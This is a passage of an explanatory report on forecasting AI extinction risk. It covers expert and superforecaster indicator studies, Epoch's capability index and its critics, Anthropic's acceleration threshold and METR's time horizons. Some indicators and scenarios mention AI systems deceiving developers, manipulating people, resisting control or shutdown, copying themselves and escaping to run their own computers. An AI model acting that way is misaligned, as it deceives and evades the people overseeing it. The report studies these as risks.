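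| Extinction-level pathogens feasible, by 2030 | In a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists, at least 60% think that someone could create a pathogen threatening human extinction within 70 years, and at least 30% think that it would probably cost under $5 million |
| Human–machine parity, by 2040 | In a two-hour exam designed to favour people, a machine beats at least two of three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading universities |
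| Power-seeking, by 2050 | Developers try to disable or destroy their own AI system, which cost at least $5 million, after it does one of the following unprompted: acquires a lot of computing power, takes over a bank account, tries to manipulate people, infiltrates infrastructure, interferes with weapons, spreads or resists control, or hacks |
| Mass deaths and a weak response, by 2050 | AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without any human in charge intending it, and within two years a panel judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10% |
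| No aligned AGI, by 2070 | No AI system meets all four conditions: at least 75% in each of 57 subjects and 90% overall on a question-answering test; 90% on interview-level programming problems; good results on the best alignment tests; and a survey in which the median safety researcher is at least 75% confident that it is truly aligned, with fewer than a tenth below 50% |
| High investment, weak safety, by 2070 | Within three years of total spending on computing for machine learning reaching $1 trillion, most of an expert panel strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous, while Congress mentions AI safety far less than it mentioned Covid in 2021 |

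Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. If the question is whether there is "no aligned AGI", the answer is "yes" in two very different futures. In one, developers have built AGI but can't get it to act as they intend. In the other, nobody has built AGI. Most people would find the first far more alarming.

The pathogen question is about what biologists believe about the next 70 years and does not mention AI, so a change in expert opinion could settle it without any change in what AI can do. The power-seeking question covers events of very different seriousness, from a system opening a bank account to one seizing weapons. It includes hacking, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would count only if the developer then tried to disable or destroy the AI system.

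### How the two groups rated them

In the table below, each score is the average share of their uncertainty about extinction that forecasters expect the question's answer to remove. The multiplier is the average factor by which their estimated probability of extinction would change if the event happened. The experts did not rate two of the questions.

| Event | Year | Superforecasters' score | Multiplier | Experts' score | Multiplier |
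|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 13 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
| An AI system deceives its developers | 2030 | 0.98% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 1.1 |
| AI takes part in nuclear weapons control | 2030 | 0.68% | 1.5 | – | – |
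| AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2030 | 0.27% | 1.1 | 0.15% | 0.8 |
| AI arms race with no clear winner | 2030 | 0.26% | 1.0 | 0.37% | 1.1 |
| AI makes companies' purchases by itself | 2030 | 0.02% | 1.0 | 0.98% | 1.6 |
| Human–machine parity | 2040 | 0.14% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 1.4 |
| Mass deaths and a weak response | 2050 | 6.34% | 23 | – | – |
| Power-seeking | 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
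| AI does executives' jobs, or research speeds up | 2050 | 0.26% | 1.3 | 1.12% | 1.2 |
| Social institutions decline | 2050 | 0.26% | 1.0 | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| High investment, weak safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |

Human–machine parity is the clearest example of a capability that experts and superforecasters interpret differently. They roughly agree on its likelihood, with superforecasters giving it a 53% chance and experts 60%. But parity would raise the experts' estimate of extinction risk by about 40% on average and leave the superforecasters' estimate unchanged. Better tests for parity would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what follows from parity.

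"No aligned AGI" is the experts' top question by a wide margin. They gave it a 46% chance, close to even, so they would learn a good deal from either answer. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried if it came true. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

For 2030, administrative disempowerment ranks first in both groups. The experts thought it more likely than the superforecasters did (37% versus 16%), and most of them rated it well, though one high score also raised their average. The groups differ on pathogens. The superforecasters would almost double their estimate of extinction risk if biologists thought such pathogens were feasible, while the experts would lower theirs slightly. Only five experts rated that question, so the drop may be noise.

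The experts found questions about 2040 to 2070 much more informative (average score 5.9%) than questions about 2030 (0.63%). The difference is statistically significant and holds when any one question or respondent is removed. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an early warning, because the answers these experts would find most informative are decades away.

Several indicators could also come true together. In early 2024 the researchers asked seven of the sceptical superforecasters about every combination of four events: disempowerment, feasible pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking. By then, the group's average estimate of the risk of extinction had risen to 0.94%, because two people had raised theirs about fourfold. The average would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four events happened and rise almost elevenfold, to about 10%, if all of them did, which is still lower than the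 experts' initial estimate.

### How much the ratings can bear

Another eight people might well have put the questions in the table in a different order. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the superforecasters' 2030 questions, or between any two questions in either group.

The same eight people might also have given different ratings at another time. They had rated most of the questions about two months earlier, in the one-minute round. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's quick and careful ratings was 0.03, which is almost no relationship. Every quick rating of the revenue question was zero, yet it came second in the careful survey. The forecaster who rated the disempowerment question 25% in the careful survey had given it only 1.8% in the quick round. Their highest quick rating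 was 43%, for the pathogen question, which they later rated 1.2%. The researchers had rewritten the pathogen question between the two rounds, which may explain part of the drop, but they had not changed the wording of the disempowerment question.

For the later questions, the two sets of scores had an overall correlation of 0.99, partly because one person twice gave mass deaths a very high rating. Outside the top two questions, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

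The filter may also have removed questions that the experts would have rated highly. For 2030, the questions ranked highest by the five people who stood in for the experts tended to get low scores from the actual experts. The experts ranked AI purchasing second, though the researchers had drawn it at random from the bottom half of the list as a check. Some of the 62 questions that were never carefully rated might have scored higher than those in the table.

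The study offers better evidence that interviews can produce better questions than those people usually forecast. Seven superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster and whether AI could make a full-length film both scored 0.00%. Among questions due after 2030, those from the interviews scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

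Some of the interview questions' advantage comes from selection, since most of them had already done well in a quick screening round and the popular questions had not been screened this way. The two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the popular questions. The websites also choose questions that people want to forecast, which are not necessarily the most informative about extinction.

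The questions also differed in topic. Alignment and harm made up only 19% of the topic labels on the websites' AI questions, but 40% of those on the interview questions. Almost half of the website labels were for faster progress or investment. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that governments that mostly monitor capabilities and investment may be giving those signals too much weight as warnings of extinction. But in their table, revenue ranked second among the superforecasters' 2030 questions, and human–machine parity ranked third overall among the experts'. Some capability measures may be informative, but their popularity doesn't show which ones.

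All these scores depend on people's predictions of how their own beliefs will change, and those predictions may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers. They have also put four of the questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast them along with extinction.

A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty lies behind it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might. One sixth is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, and four sixths is reasonable if they ask whether one could. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance of this kind, and recommends methods that report both figures. A sceptic's 0.25% could mean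 that they have ruled out most routes to extinction, or only that they know of few. New evidence about an unfamiliar route should matter more in the second case.

### What would bring the two sides closer

The institute also tried to find out whether discussion would help. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. All eight superforecasters from *Conditional Trees* took part, so the two studies are not independent. Rosenberg and Karger later described the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

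For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, argued online and met on video calls to forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes a lasting collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not what changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

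The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change people's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would take a positive finding seriously because it would demonstrate what they had previously seen only in theory. A negative finding would reassure the worried group, since years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

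Even so, the expected effect was small. For a typical pair of opponents, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions would narrow the gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

An invented example shows why it is hard to do better. Suppose a worried participant at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12% both give a positive finding a 40% chance. A positive finding would raise the worried participant to 29% and the sceptic to 0.24%, while a negative one would lower them to 14% and 0.04%. The gap between them would then be about 28.8 points after a positive finding or 14.0 after a negative one. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average gap is 19.9 points, the same as the gap they started with. If they agree on the chance of a finding, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average, however much each would learn from it. They can expect that only if they also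 disagree about how likely the finding is, so that the result surprises one of them more than the other.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities mattered little to either group. The median sceptic already gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, so further evidence that AI will reach that level would add little to what they already believe.

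They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Timing accounts for part of the gap, since over the next thousand years the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median worried participant a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

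Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future, while the worried group gave them more weight. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the worried side has to rely on theory because it is predicting a break with history. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one isn't good enough. That reply is weaker because the forecasters' records come mostly from questions with answers within a year or two, and the events in dispute are more distant.

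Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This is reasonable if those peers have studied the evidence independently. But if they are all taking cues from one another, a shift in opinion could spread without much new evidence, and a survey of experts would be a poor indicator of the danger.

A visible disaster could make some experts less worried if they expect it to prompt a strong response. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why the experts in *Conditional Trees* thought administrative disempowerment would nearly double the risk, when it might instead frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that these experts might not expect that sort of incident to provoke a strong response. In *Roots of Disagreement*, a series of increasingly serious incidents that killed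 many people or caused great damage would have lowered the worried group's estimate of the final risk, mostly because they expected people to take the danger more seriously afterwards. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question also involved mass deaths, but it specified that the world's response had failed.

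## General ability as a single scale

Participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* expected to learn little from general progress in AI, partly because both sides already thought it was coming. But many charts of AI progress show general ability, and some researchers have tried to reduce it to one number.

A single score for general ability is attractive because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For example, a model that beats its rivals at science questions usually beats them at programming too. If benchmark results were unrelated, combining them would make little sense. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can summarise the results as an IQ.

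A combined number also avoids the problem of saturation, when strong models all score near a benchmark's maximum and it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in *Interpreting ECI* that this usually takes one to three years. Benchmarks can also be too hard to separate weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

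Epoch's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Ho and colleagues at Epoch and Google DeepMind developed the statistical method.

### How the index works

The method rests on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is a model's result on a benchmark, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. This is the formula from educational testing given earlier for single tasks, applied here to whole benchmarks. The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

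The slope depends on the mix of questions, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most, so the slope is steep. If they vary from easy to very hard, scores climb slowly over a wide range of ability.

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. Rearranging the formula gives each model's distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

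C − D = (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

| Score | Score ÷ (1 − score) | C − D if α = 1 | C − D if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 7.33 | 2 | 1 |

With a slope of 1, the weakest model (27%) is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the strongest (88%) is two units above it. The step from 50% to 88% is therefore twice as large in capability as the step from 27% to 50%, although it covers only about 1.7 times as many percentage points. With a slope of 2, every gap halves, because the same scores reflect smaller differences in capability when the slope is steeper.

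Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a model tested on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1. If an old model scores 27% on the easier benchmark and a newer model scores 88%, the newer model is three units ahead. If the newer model scores 27% on the harder benchmark and the newest model scores 50%, the newest model is one unit ahead of the newer model and therefore four units ahead of the old one.

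Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' abilities. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then adjusted every C, D and α to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the real scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5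 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One number predicts a model's benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. But some companies' models consistently do better on certain kinds of tasks than that number predicts. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

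A single scale works less well when it includes people. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models show the reverse. A single number cannot rank people both above a model on the puzzles and below it on the science. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scales for this reason. The date when AI passes "human level" therefore depends on the skills in question.

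### The index since 2023

The values below for GPT-4, o1 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the value for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on that model.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

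Small score gaps between rival models mean little. Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a spread equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent pace.

Epoch AI's main finding from the index is that progress sped up in April 2024. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards, but warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. This was roughly when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the faster pace has held.

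Ho and colleagues had found much the same break in their original data. Progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling their test for acceleration required. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, the test gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes for further investigation.

### Why the steps may not be equal

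In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis accepts that the index ranks models in roughly the right order but denies that it shows how far apart they are. A claim that progress has sped up depends on those distances, because it compares the size of one year's gain with another's.

Lewis's premise is that benchmark scores, like exam marks, establish only an order. He replaced each model's index value with its rank and found that the two correlated at about 0.97, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index.

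The size of the steps depends on the assumed curve. On a logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 88% counts for twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that flattens out at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data equally well. On that line, the first rise counts for only about 1.7 times as much as the second.

Lewis concedes that replacing one curve with the other would barely change the overall chart. He worries more that the method requires every benchmark to have the same curve, apart from shifts or stretches. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way. Without that assumption, the data again give only an order.

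An example with three hypothetical models shows how much freedom this leaves. The models are released a year apart and take a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Score | Capability C | Rewritten as 2ᶜ | Rewritten as log₂ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 73% | 3 | 8 | 1.58 |

On the original scale, C, progress is steady at one unit a year. On the 2ᶜ scale, it accelerates, with a gain of two units in the first year and four in the next. On the logarithmic scale, it slows down. Someone who prefers the 2ᶜ scale can still predict every score exactly by taking the logarithm before applying the formula, so the scores cannot show which scale is right. The argument for C is the convention that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve.

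The choice of benchmarks causes another problem, because designers aim for tests that separate the models available at the time. If progress in AI is slowing, but each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last and covers a narrower range of ability, models could still climb from 20% to 80% on each one as quickly as before. The method can detect this by estimating steeper slopes for the newer benchmarks, but this again works only if all the benchmarks follow the same type of curve.

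Lewis's last premise is that a score is connected only loosely, in two steps, to what people care about. A score on a mathematics benchmark reflects skill at answering mathematics questions, which is only part of being good at mathematics. If designers gave every benchmark a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability would always multiply the odds of success by about 2.7. The unit would then have a definite meaning, but it would still be a unit of skill at benchmark questions.

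Gains in general ability may not translate evenly into usefulness. An autopilot that gets 99% of its decisions right may be as useless as one that gets 90% right, and it may become safe to use only with the last fraction of a per cent. But in scientific research, an AI system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts might already be transformative, and further gains might matter much less.

### Another explanation for the 2024 acceleration

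Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration may come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at these tasks, so adding the benchmarks tilts the general scale in their favour. If the new benchmarks also discriminate more sharply between models, even steady progress can look like acceleration.

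In the earlier example, P, Q and R improve by one unit a year. Suppose P and Q take the old benchmark, and Q and R take a newer one with the same difficulty but a slope of 2. On the old benchmark, Q comes out one unit ahead of P. On the new one, Q still scores 50%, but R scores 88% instead of the 73% it would have scored on the old one. An analyst who knows the new slope will correctly place R one unit ahead of Q, but one who assumes the slope is still 1 will place R two units ahead and conclude that progress was twice as fast in the second year.

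Ho and colleagues' method estimates each benchmark's slope, so it should correct for sharper tests if its other assumptions hold. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. He calls this far from conclusive. The newer tests might really be sharper, with the method correcting for them properly, or the older ones might look less sharp only because most of the models in the data are too strong for them.

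Users' impressions give a little reason to doubt Ho and colleagues' scale. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 on it may be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many people found the later advance less impressive. If those people were right, a unit near the top of the scale represents less progress than one near the bottom, and some of the acceleration would disappear. Ho and colleagues offer two other explanations. More notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the change in smaller steps, and the data on early models are sparse.

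### What the replies establish

One reply is that the index agrees with a separate measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

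This correlation is good evidence that the index measures something broader than skill at particular exam questions. It is weaker evidence that equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability, because Ho and colleagues compared the index with the logarithm of the time horizon. On their figures, a model that gains 0.55 units can complete tasks about 7.6 times as long. Repeated each year, that gain is linear growth on the index but exponential growth in hours, and the correlation doesn't show which better describes the growth of ability. Lewis also suspects that both measures switched to harder, sharper tests at about the same point, so they might show the same false acceleration.

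To check Epoch's method, Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times with some of the benchmarks dropped at random. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise with those whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, which is less than three months' progress and not a statistically significant difference. These checks make it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks or selective reporting produced the long-run rise, but removing benchmarks at random would not reveal a bias that most of the newer ones share.

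Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more direct check by fitting several kinds of trend to four measures and comparing how well each trend predicted later results. The index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a mathematics index showed an acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The findings held when Epoch changed how it chose and spaced the model releases, so more frequent releases probably don't explain them.

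WeirdML, a set of machine learning programming tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

Epoch notes that the three accelerating measures come mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can use the results in training. The acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. This fits both Epoch's account, in which models improved faster at certain tasks, and Lewis's, in which the tests shifted towards those tasks. On either account, "AI progress nearly doubled in 2024" is too broad a summary.

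Refitting the index with only the benchmarks that existed before each model could help distinguish between the two accounts. Lewis expects the acceleration to shrink slightly but remain. He would not treat that as proof of the scale, but he thinks that if the acceleration depended on the choice of curve, that would be strong evidence against the scale.

Another reply is that many questions don't need equal steps. One reader told Lewis that if every measure of AI ability keeps improving, the exact shape of the curve usually doesn't matter. The order of the models is enough to tell which company leads, whether a new model is stronger than anything tested before, and how far behind a rival is in time. If one company reaches a given score in March and another reaches it in September, the second is six months behind at that level on any of the scales for P, Q and R. Counting ranks over time is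 less reliable, because a company can release one large upgrade as a hundred small ones and seem to make a hundred times as much progress.

Lewis accepts that the index measures slightly more than order. People can sensibly judge that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland, even without a unit of democracy. In the same way, he thinks AI ability is closer to a straight-line function of the index than to a straight-line function of the index raised to the power of 250. That rules out absurd scales but leaves plenty of reasonable ones. On some of these, the pace nearly doubled in 2024, while on others it rose much less.

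### What a general score says about catastrophe

Neither Epoch AI nor Ho and colleagues set a danger threshold on the index. Epoch describes absolute values as meaningless on their own, and Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 would mean. A model that scores 167 is much more capable than one that scores 126, but the score doesn't show whether the model could help someone grow a virus or could escape its developer's control. In terms of the five premises, the index provides evidence about how fast scores are rising but very little about which abilities a scenario requires.

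Evaluators could set a threshold on the index indirectly, using Epoch's published curves, which convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. If they decided that 80% on a hacking test marked the start of serious danger, the curve would give the matching index value. But the decision about danger would rest entirely on the hacking test, and the conversion would only add error, since models with the same index value can differ in hacking skill.

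A threshold on general ability can miss specialised models. Epoch warns that these may get a low index value despite being very capable in their own field, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe. Epoch also publishes narrower indices that are closer to what a misuse scenario requires, including one for cyber ability that uses tests outside the general index. But it puts them on the same scale as the general index, so a high value shows how a model ranks against other models, not whether it has the skill an attack would need.

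Anthropic, however, has set a threshold for the speed of progress in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes, the threshold is met when overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

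The published measurement comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main figure: since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

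The claim that progress is now "twice as fast" depends on the scale having equal steps. The same models might show a speedup of 1.4 times on a scale that compresses the upper end, and 3 times on one that stretches it. The figure also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 when recent unreleased models were added, and that the case for a lasting acceleration is much weaker from public models alone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Epoch's public index has shown no similar doubling since GPT-5.

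METR also used evidence other than the index. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder and promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

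A threshold on speed can warn people that they will have less time to prepare, without showing that current models are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models at the time was low.

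## The length of task a system can complete

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It is easier to interpret than a capability index because it is measured in hours and minutes of skilled human work. METR researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR publishes new values in an online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

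A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and that time serves only as a measure of difficulty. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

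### From human times to a horizon

METR first hires professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, and times them as they work through each task as fast as they can. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. In the original suite they ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

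It then gives the model the same tasks, along with tools and software that carries out the model's commands. The model tries each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts per task for the earlier measurements.) Reviewers check the attempts for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t))

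Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and a is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. Epoch's index uses the same formula, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. METR improves on the index by basing difficulty on the time people need, whereas Ho and colleagues had to infer it from the models' own scores.

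### The values so far

METR has published three sets of time-horizon values, which shouldn't be mixed. In January 2026 it moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, adding long tasks and removing some flawed ones. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the mild penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

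| Model (release or test) | Old suite | New suite, before the correction | New suite, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 3.5 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | – | 1 h | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 4 h 53 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | – | 11 h 59 min |
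| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (March 2026) | – | – | At least 16 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | – | – | 11.3 h to over 270 h, depending on how cheating counts |

tdo (2025) gives the old figure for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, rounds the old figure for Opus 4.5 to 4 hours 50 minutes. The middle column comes from METR's January 2026 release. Lewis quotes the corrected values for the two Opus models.

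Opus 4.5 has three different horizons in the table, although the model did not change. Comparing figures from different columns can therefore overstate progress. Going from GPT-5's old figure to Opus 4.5's January figure gives a 2.3-fold increase, while using the January figures for both models gives a 1.5-fold increase.

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Its January 2026 release gave doubling times of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that release, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). All the January figures predate the correction, and the shortest doubling times are also based on the fewest models.

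Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the results barely constrain the upper end of the curve, and its 50% horizon might be anywhere from 20 to 200 hours.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task requires judgement (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

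### Why long tasks matter for catastrophe

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR originally justified the measure by arguing that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. If so, a benchmark of short questions can miss what holds them back. A model may know how to rent a server, move files and repair a program, and still be unable to keep a project going for a week.

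Several catastrophic scenarios require projects of this kind. Most AI research takes weeks or months, so a system that could only do short tasks would need people to plan the work and put the pieces together. A system that had escaped control would have to obtain computers, keep them running and recover from its own mistakes without help. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called the measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

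The measure also lets people state a danger threshold in ordinary words. Someone might argue that an escape requires a month of unbroken skilled work, and others could dispute that estimate, which they couldn't do with an index value of 180. But a threshold in hours is only useful if the model is reliable enough for the scenario and the scenario's tasks resemble the ones METR used.

### How reliable is half the time?

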